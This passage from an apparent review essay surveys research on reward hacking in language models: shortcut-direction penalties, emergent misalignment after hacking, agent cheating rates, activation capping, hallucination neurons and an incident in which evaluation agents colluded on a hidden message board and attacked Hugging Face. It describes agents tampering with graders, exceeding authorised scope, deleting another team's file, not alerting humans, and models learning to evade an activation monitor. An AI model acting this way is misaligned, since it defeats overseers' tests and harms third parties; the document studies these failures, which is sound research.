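The result is impressive because the sentences were so unlike code. But they were about metrics and evaluators, so the direction may represent "getting credit without doing the work" more than shortcuts in general. The scores also measure only detection. A test function that prints a success message is an example of claiming credit without work, and the activations could reflect that text after the model has written it. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before its final output, so the finished text probably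 doesn't fully explain the activations.

### What the penalty achieved

Wu and Tang used the direction to change the training. For each attempt they computed a shortcut score and converted it to z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. If z was above zero, they changed the reward from r to

r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the same function that probes use. They did this before computing the advantages. (The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. All attempts in a group share a prompt, so their scores would then be identical and the penalty would never apply. The score must come from the attempt itself.)

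If the two hacks in the group of eight have the same high shortcut score and the other six attempts have the same low one, each hack has a z of about 1.73. With α = 2, the reward for each hack falls from 3.5 to about −2.4. Its advantage is then −1.45, and the honest solution's is 1.89. With α = 1, a hack would still get a reward of about 0.53, slightly more than an honest failure. That may explain why Phi's hacking rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

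The table gives results after training. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the loophole open and problem solving with it closed.

| Model | Training | Hacking rate | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 61.2% |
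| Phi-4-mini | Loophole, shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, no penalty | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, penalty from an AI judge | 23.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole, shortcut penalty | 15.1% | 5.1% | 47.6% |

The penalty removed most of the hacking and restored most of the lost ability, including on HumanEval, a set of coding problems from outside the training data. LeetCode scores were still lower than after training with no loophole, by 3.2 points for Phi and 1.7 points for Llama. The penalty had almost no effect on scores when there was no loophole to exploit. Phi solved 15.0% of problems instead of 15.2%, and Llama's score didn't change. The penalty also reduced hacking in two newer Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other.

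The bigger problem is that about a quarter of Phi's attempts were still hacks. One reason could be that the penalty compares each attempt only with others in its group. If all eight attempts in a group are hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward.

Wu and Tang also tried removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the models generated their attempts. Phi still hacked 72.3% of the time and Llama 53.4%. The direction is a good sign of hacking, but these models could hack even when little of it was present.

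### Whether hacking spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to fake test results might also become less trustworthy in general. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its models, after learning to hack real training environments, also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes the spread from hacking to other misbehavior as strong and consistent across Anthropic's evaluations. But nobody outside the company could examine the model or the environments.

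The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The models solved programming problems in an environment with three loopholes. They could return an object that counts as equal to any answer, end the test program early with a success code, or alter the test report.

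The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the researchers described the hacks in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In the document version, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks, and left the hacks out of the instructions.

All four models learned to reward hack in the prompted version under most settings, despite the instruction. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to do it, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

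Golechha and colleagues then ran six evaluations of broader misbehavior. An AI judge counted a response as misaligned only if it showed clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking. The table below shows the rates for four of the evaluations and the average over all six. The prompted rows come from runs with some of the worst misbehavior.

| Model and version | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Open-ended questions | Average of six |
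|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 18% | 1% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 27% | 7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 4% | 18% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

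Misbehavior varied widely between evaluations, which the averages don't show. In the first document run of Olmo 7B, the four rates shown add up to 77 percentage points, 65 of them from framing a colleague. Dividing 77 by the six evaluations gives the average of 12.8%, so the other two evaluations must have found essentially no misbehavior. The same calculation holds in every row.

Hacking did not cause all of the misbehavior. As a baseline, the researchers trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B's average misbehavior rate in the document version was clearly above its baseline. Olmo 7B had higher rates, but its baseline had also drifted toward misbehavior, so the effect of hacking was less certain. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, training on the invented documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack in the prompted version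 with hardly any increase in misbehavior. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, GPT-OSS 120B's average fell significantly, while one run of Olmo 7B framed a colleague 71% of the time.

If hacking changed a model's general character, misbehavior should rise across many kinds of situations, as Anthropic reported. In the open models, it rose mainly in one of two scenarios, depending on the model. That looks more like a habit spreading to some situations than a change in character. The open models may also be poorly suited to testing this. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, a method known to cause broad misalignment in other models, its average misbehavior rose by only about 4 points.

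*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) later found again that reward hacking raised misbehavior, this time in a separate open-source environment and averaged over four or five training runs for each condition. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, reduced the misbehavior. This suggests that what a model learns from a hack depends on whether it was told to avoid the hack or allowed to use it, even if the code is the same.

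A model can develop a general tendency to cheat at coding without developing a general tendency to do harm. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits became more likely to use others. Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. Golechha and colleagues found little broad misbehavior in the larger GPT-OSS model.

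Some evidence links reward hacking to dishonesty inside a model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B, which hacked 27% of coding tasks whose tests they had made impossible to pass honestly. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates moments when it commits to a hack from moments when it declines one. They then had the model write short stories in which the main character has something to lose by answering a question truthfully. When they added the direction during writing, the characters lied more often. Steering the other way made the characters more honest, but the effect was smaller.

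That result is hard to reconcile with Wu and Tang's finding that a deception direction tracked hacking only weakly, though the models and directions differ. It shows that hacking and lying share some of the model's internal mechanisms, so one could plausibly spread to the other. But Meek and colleagues steered a model that writes fiction, so their result doesn't show that learning to hack would make the same model lie to a user.

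### Rewarded, yet represented as different

Even when the reward favors hacking, models represent it as different from honest work. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that models represent this difference before they learn to hack. Ustaomeroglu and Qu started with the original GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked, and had another language model write sample solutions. Some used an exploit, some considered and rejected one, and some never mentioned one. They ran these texts through the original model and trained a monitor on its activations.

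The monitor was then applied, without adjustment, to 553 responses from the version of GPT-OSS-20B that the UK institute had trained to hack. It identified the tokens where the model committed to a hack or wrote one, with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms. Another model found reasoning related to exploits in ten of those false alarms. Because the training examples included rejected exploits, the monitor had to detect more than mentions of cheating.

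The original model could represent the difference between reward hacking and doing the task before reinforcement learning made hacking common. It probably learned this in pretraining, since people write a great deal about cheating and gaming metrics and seldom confuse them with doing the job. The reward did not distinguish between the two, so GRPO reinforced both. The model continued to represent them differently while producing more of the kind that was easier to achieve.

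Ustaomeroglu and Qu also changed the activations to lower the monitor's score whenever it rose above 0.5. On 64 problems, detected hacking fell from 37.5% to zero. The model still solved the 12 problems it had previously solved without hacking, plus two more, although more responses ended without an answer. This is much better causal evidence than Wu and Tang's, and it suggests that the mechanism behind hacking in this model is largely separable from its ability to solve problems.

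*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of the weight changes early and later in training. The similarity between the two was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. A supporter of the aberration view could take the lower similarity as a sign that training goes off course when hacking begins, but a model that switches strategies partway through would probably show such a change whether the new strategy was good or bad.

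*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* suggests that an important part of what changes when a model learns to hack is how it processes the prompt, before it writes anything. Copying prompt activations from one model to another could transfer hacking or reduce it. Penalizing changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt kept hacking below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. On this account, training can change what the model takes the task to be without removing its ability to recognize a hack.

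The hacking model does what its training rewarded, even though it departs from what its developer wanted and from how it behaved before training. The separable mechanism therefore doesn't make reward hacking an aberration. Similarly, a removable part of the quiz network made it guess birthdays whenever a name was familiar, but the scoring rule had rewarded those guesses.

The distinction can also fade if training acts on it directly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the monitor's score to the training loss, so the model could lower the loss by changing its activations. After 720 steps, the original monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking when they were run through the trained model. When the researchers used the monitor only to reduce the reward for flagged attempts, hacking stayed near zero and the monitor still caught nearly all the known examples.

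## Cheating by AI agents in tests and in use

AI agents already available to the public also cheat, even though no experiment taught them to. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, told OpenAI's o3 to win a chess game against an engine it could not beat. In 88% of its runs o3 hacked the software instead, and it never won normally. Ward (2026) wrote in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued the objective that the researchers had set.

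Such cheating could be a rare lapse, which would turn up now and then without much pattern, or a standing disposition, which would show up reliably under certain conditions. A low overall rate doesn't rule out a disposition, because those conditions may seldom occur.

### From 0.8% to 62.8% of runs

On December 1, 2026, a security company launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

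Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that needed to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is closer to recklessness than to faking a test result, so the rates include more than narrowly defined reward hacking.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
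|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is large. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of neighboring models therefore means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance.

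An average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of its runs in every scenario. The first has a disposition to cheat under narrow conditions, while the second looks more like a model with occasional lapses.

The spread shows that cheating is common but that an agent can be capable without cheating often. Training is the most likely reason for the differences, since developers choose their models' rewards and practice tasks. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, which suggests that a developer can change its rate within a generation or so. But Gray Swan measured the rates without testing what caused them. The models also differ in skill, and a model that can do a task honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. Some models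 may also behave better because they recognize that they are being tested.

### How much the situation matters

The same models can cheat at very different rates depending on their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

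Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from unclear rules. Looking up a published solution is normal in most programming work, and an agent might not treat it as off limits unless told. Unclear rules can't explain all of the cheating, because eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

Estimates also depend on how closely people look. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, another set of results on security tasks. That is a share of all logs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes only, but this difference can't explain a hundredfold gap.

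*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects cases in which agents went to some trouble to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, a rate that is hard to describe as a lapse. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers online. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the actions its agents were using, the agents tried to get the same result with other commands.

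Agents also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated.

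The effect carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The agents evidently could cheat all along, and seeing an example made them far more likely to do so, which fits a disposition to cheat that examples can trigger.

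Evidence from everyday use is weaker. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which also involved some deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 incidents from public posts. An AI classifier labeled 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking and 1,566 (43%) as overeagerness. The two collections show that agents also cheat outside tests, but nobody has verified the reports, and neither collection counts the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often it happens.

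### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

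In ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Agents were clearly told that they should use only that vulnerability and would fail if they used another approach. But an estimated 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited that way, which the test's developers had not intended.

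OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. On July 8, one agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on July 11. Many runs ended abruptly the next day for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

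Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were looking for information about the test's grader and ways to fool it, although press reports described them as looking for the test's answers. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the grader to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts.

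OpenAI was not using such a grader. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had. The agents therefore did not need the attack even to cheat, and were trying to satisfy a grader they had imagined.

#### What the agents' reasoning shows

The agents' written reasoning leaves little doubt that they knew the attack was unwanted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task.

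Agents that recognized what was happening rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. One agent's stated reason was that reporting was not its task.

One agent, however, called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a third objected that this would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person. So these models sometimes applied ethical limits, but the limit on attacking Hugging Face did little to stop them once hundreds of others were doing it. That resembles the effect of example in Vaid's experiments.

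Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior, but the investigators did not look into that possibility.

#### What remains unknown about the origin

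The investigators' evidence indicated that about 95% of the agents came from OpenAI's "highly-persistent internal model", a research model that the company said it had not intended for production. Nearly all the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running with some of its cybersecurity safeguards off for the test. At the Black Hat security conference, the company also disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

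That disclosure matters for choosing between the aberration and default views. If agents in training earned higher rewards after using such boards, the July attack would extend something OpenAI had unintentionally reinforced; otherwise, the cooperation would need another explanation. Wijk and colleagues could not determine which was true, because how the behavior arose in training was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained the research model, and the investigators could not run that model themselves.

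The July runs were an evaluation, and METR's report did not examine training. Meek and colleagues nevertheless cite the report when they blame the incident largely on misconfigured training environments.

The report has other limits. Its main collection of transcripts comes from agents that had found the message board, so it provides little evidence about the many thousands that had not. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

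### Hacking and declining in Qwen3.5-27B

The July transcripts show what agents wrote before they cheated but not what happened inside the models. Meek and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B, the open model in which they had found a link between hacking and lying. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of ordinary programming problems that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in 2025, with tests corrupted so that a correct program fails them. An agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by writing special answers for the faulty tests.

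The researchers collected 103 transcripts, each from a different task and up to 120 turns long. The model successfully hacked the tests in 42 of them and did not in the other 61. Because the same model cheats on some impossible tasks and not on others, the researchers can compare the two choices.

Another AI model marked the sentences in which Qwen committed to a hack and those in which it explicitly declined one. Meek and colleagues calculated a direction for hacking and another for declining by taking the average activation during each kind of sentence and subtracting the average over the rest of the same transcript. They used only transcripts that ended in a hack, so the declining sentences came from runs in which Qwen turned down a hack at one point but still cheated.

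The two directions had a cosine of 0.35, although one might expect them to be opposites, with a cosine near −1. Unrelated directions in such a large space usually have a cosine near zero. If each direction, scaled to length one, is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, then the shared part accounts for 35% of each direction's squared length.

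The likely reason is that hacking and declining happen at similar moments. In both cases the model has stopped exploring and is about to act, either by editing the code to fool the tests or by submitting a program that fails them. To check this, the researchers took turns that contained neither choice and computed a third direction by comparing activations shortly before an action with activations much earlier in the turn. As the action approached, activations moved along this direction both in turns that ended in a hack and in those that ended in an honest submission, while the two kinds of turn separated along another direction.

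#### Limiting activation above a threshold

To isolate the difference, Meek and colleagues subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction, which cancels the common part, and scaled the result to length one. Call it u. They then limited activation along u while the model reasoned, a method called activation capping:

h′ = h − max(0, h·u − τ)·u.

Here τ is the threshold. With τ = −8, a reading of −3 is 5 above it, so the method subtracts 5u and brings the reading down to −8. A reading of −10 stays as it is. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount.

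They tested the method on 30 tasks, running each one twice. They measured ability on the original versions of the same problems, which had correct tests.

| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

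Capping removed nearly all the cheating with no clear loss of ability, but with only 60 runs per row, a real loss of several points could go unnoticed. At a threshold of −8, cheating fell by 24 points but honest submissions rose by only 12, so some runs ended with neither cheating nor an honest submission.

The opposite of the direction u also points partly toward finishing the task, because a model that declines to hack usually submits its failing program next. So part of the effect may come from making the model more likely to stop.

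Written rules against reward hacking worked about as well as capping. But most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers added a sentence to the task telling the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests.

The effect carried over only partly to tasks without code. On 309 written requests that invite the model to game a stated measure, Qwen cheated 42% of the time. Steering against u, which was derived entirely from coding, reduced this to 28% and produced almost no broken answers. Capping along a different direction, which the researchers had optimized on coding transcripts, reduced it to 34%. Optimizing that direction again to favor short refusals to cheat lowered the rate to 18%, but broken answers rose from 4% to 8%. The researchers also had to choose new thresholds for these tasks. The model's representation of cheating is therefore broader than tampering with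 tests.

### Persistence or a decision to cheat

This evidence can be read as showing that cheating is persistence carried past a limit. Developers reward agents for continuing after their first attempts fail, and an agent with that habit may continue when only forbidden routes are left. Many of the clearest cases fit this reading. The chess engine was unbeatable, many ExploitGym targets could not be exploited as instructed, and ImpossibleBench rules out honest success by design. The overlap between hacking and declining also fits, if it reflects pressure to end the task. On this reading, cheating is default behavior, and the limit is the outside standard by which it counts as a failure.

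The other reading is that the agent makes a distinct, recognizable decision to cheat. Agents in the July incident identified the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. In Qwen, the moment the model commits to a hack differs measurably from the moment it declines one. Capping that difference stops the cheating, and the model still solves problems. Persistence alone also does not explain Gray Swan's figures, unless the models that cheat least also give up most easily.

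The readings are compatible, since persistence could lead an agent to a point where it can cheat, and a separable mechanism could then determine whether it does. But a separable mechanism supports the aberration view only if cheating departs from how the model normally works. That might be true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheats in 0.8% of runs, but it isn't true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats in most runs.

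Meek and colleagues could not measure how much persistence contributes, because they constructed u to leave out what hacking and declining have in common. Researchers could weaken that common part and give the model very hard but solvable problems. If cheating and honest solutions both became rarer, the same persistence would probably be causing both.

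## Whether the failures share a cause

The four failures have different mechanisms, but in each one the model gives a person or a scoring program something that looks like what they asked for. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single cause, either inside the network or in the way developers train it. Others have studied whether a model repeats the same errors or makes different ones each time, which can look like a clue to their cause.

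### Neurons that predict fabrication

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause in single neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward block computes. The block multiplies each number by a fixed vector and outputs the sum of the results. Even a small model like Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons.

The researchers selected neurons in four steps.

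1. They asked a model trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 cases where it was right every time and 1,000 where it was wrong every time and never declined.
2. They had GPT-4o mark the words that contained the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added by the length of the block's whole output. They averaged this ratio over the answer words and, separately, over the other words.
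4. They trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses.

The classifier computes σ(θ·x), where x lists the neurons' ratios and θ lists their weights. Training minimizes

prediction loss + λ·Σ|θⱼ|.

The second term penalizes every weight, so most end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons. Llama-3.1-8B had roughly ten in total.

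The table shows how often the classifier correctly judged new answers. The figures in parentheses come from classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Web questions (NQ-Open) | Biomedical (BioASQ) | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
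| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. They did worse only in Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, although the paper says they did better in every model and setting. The high scores on invented entities also need some caution. The right response to a question about a made-up medicine is to decline, so the classifier may partly be distinguishing answers from refusals. That would explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

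### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues suspect that H-Neurons represent something broader than factual error, a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety, which they call over-compliance. On this account, a model invents an answer because the user asked for one, and the guessing that exam-style grading rewards is one example of over-compliance.

To test the idea, they multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 and gave the models four kinds of prompt:

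- questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- questions about a passage that contains invented facts
- the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- 390 harmful questions inside jailbreak templates

Compliance generally rose with the factor in all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. Judging by the axes of the published plots, these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, so raising it from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) would add about seven to nine points. The curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased.

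The effect on jailbreaks is striking because the neurons were chosen on trivia questions, but the experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but describe no such comparison for scaling, so some of the change could come from disturbing the network in general. The passage test is also a poor measure of over-compliance because it counts a model as compliant when the model answers from the passage, which is often what a user wants. A model that read less well would also look less compliant.

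The biggest omission is that none of the four tests measures whether suppressing H-Neurons reduces wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The false-premise test comes closest, but it measures whether the model objects to the question. The experiment therefore links neurons that predict fabrication to sycophancy and jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that those neurons cause fabrication.

Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the base version of each model, and the classifiers still detected wrong answers well above chance. Post-training had generally changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. These results suggest that the neurons acquired their role in pretraining, much like the opinion heads, which fits the default view. But "over-compliance" is an odd name for that role, because a base model has no user to comply with. In a base model, the same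 neurons might only make a specific continuation more likely than a vague one.

### What the follow-up studies found

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons chosen in one field detect errors in another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and six tasks: general trivia, legal holdings, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgments and finding vulnerabilities in code. For each task, they selected neurons and trained a classifier in nearly the same way as Gao and colleagues, then tested it on all six.

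The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. Those trained on trivia scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on other tasks. Classifiers transferred somewhat better between law and science, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some transfers were far below chance. In one model, neurons chosen on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, so they tended to be more active when the model was right.

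Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields have different hallucination mechanisms, but they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's profits as positive has misjudged the sentence but invented nothing. Several tasks also have only two or three possible answers. If a model's mistakes on one task mostly consist of answering "yes" too often, a classifier trained to detect errors could do well there by detecting "yes", then fail on a task where the usual mistake is "no". The poor transfer between tasks is good evidence against a universal signal for error, but weaker evidence against one for fabrication.

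They also scaled the neurons' activations in three models. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less. Neither change was statistically significant. They interpret the neurons as markers of error that are too weak to control it.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chosen neurons are special. Detection worked again in both models they tried. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers using four to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web questions.

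But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a close substitute, meaning an unselected neuron whose activity correlated with theirs at more than 0.7. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty is known to often leave only one of them in the selection, and which one depends on small accidents in the data. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, two selections shared on average only 45–69% of their combined neurons. When they used a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices stayed near the top.

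The biomedical and web questions had no selected neurons in common, but the classifier from each worked above chance on the other, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.809. The models apparently carry a signal of factual error across many neurons, of which the method selects a few. This also helps reconcile the two follow-ups. Detection transfers when both datasets ask for facts, as here, and mostly fails when one asks for a judgment about sentiment or code.

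#### The drop in accuracy

Cavus and colleagues then switched off nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and tested it on 500 trivia questions. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Their scoring counted any response that declined to answer as incorrect, so the drop may not mean that the neurons also help the model give correct answers.

That rule can't cause a drop by itself. If suppression turns a wrong answer into "I don't know", the score doesn't change, because both count as errors. For accuracy to fall, the model must have lost some correct answers. The score doesn't show what replaced them or what happened to the answers that were already wrong. The following numbers are invented, except for the totals of correct answers, and assume that the model declined no questions at first.

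| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 248 | 0 | 252 |
| After, if the model became more cautious | 236 | 72 | 192 |
| After, if the model's recall got worse | 236 | 0 | 264 |

Both outcomes give 47.2% accuracy. In the first, suppression prevents 60 fabrications but also loses 12 correct answers, as the over-compliance hypothesis would predict. In the second, suppression only does harm. Reporting declined and wrong answers separately would show which one occurred.

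The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Accuracy was 48.2% with random neurons from the same layers, so disturbing almost any neurons might account for more than half of the drop. The significance test compared suppression only with the unaltered model, not with the random neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. The scoring also treated refusals as errors, so a question the model declined all ten times would have counted as a hallucination when the researchers chose the neurons. Gao and colleagues had excluded such cases.

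The studies provide evidence of a shared signal of factual error, but little reason to think it causes all four failures. A more modest version of the over-compliance idea is still plausible. A model that fabricates or answers a harmful request starts an answer when it could decline. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that a model's different reasons for declining affect this same choice. If H-Neurons make the model more likely to answer at that point, amplifying them would increase both fabrication and harmful compliance, even though fabrication comes from missing knowledge and harmful compliance from an attacker's wording. Reward hacking fits less well, because an agent that hacks a test has usually already accepted the task, and none of these studies tested reward hacking.

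### The gap between proxy and purpose

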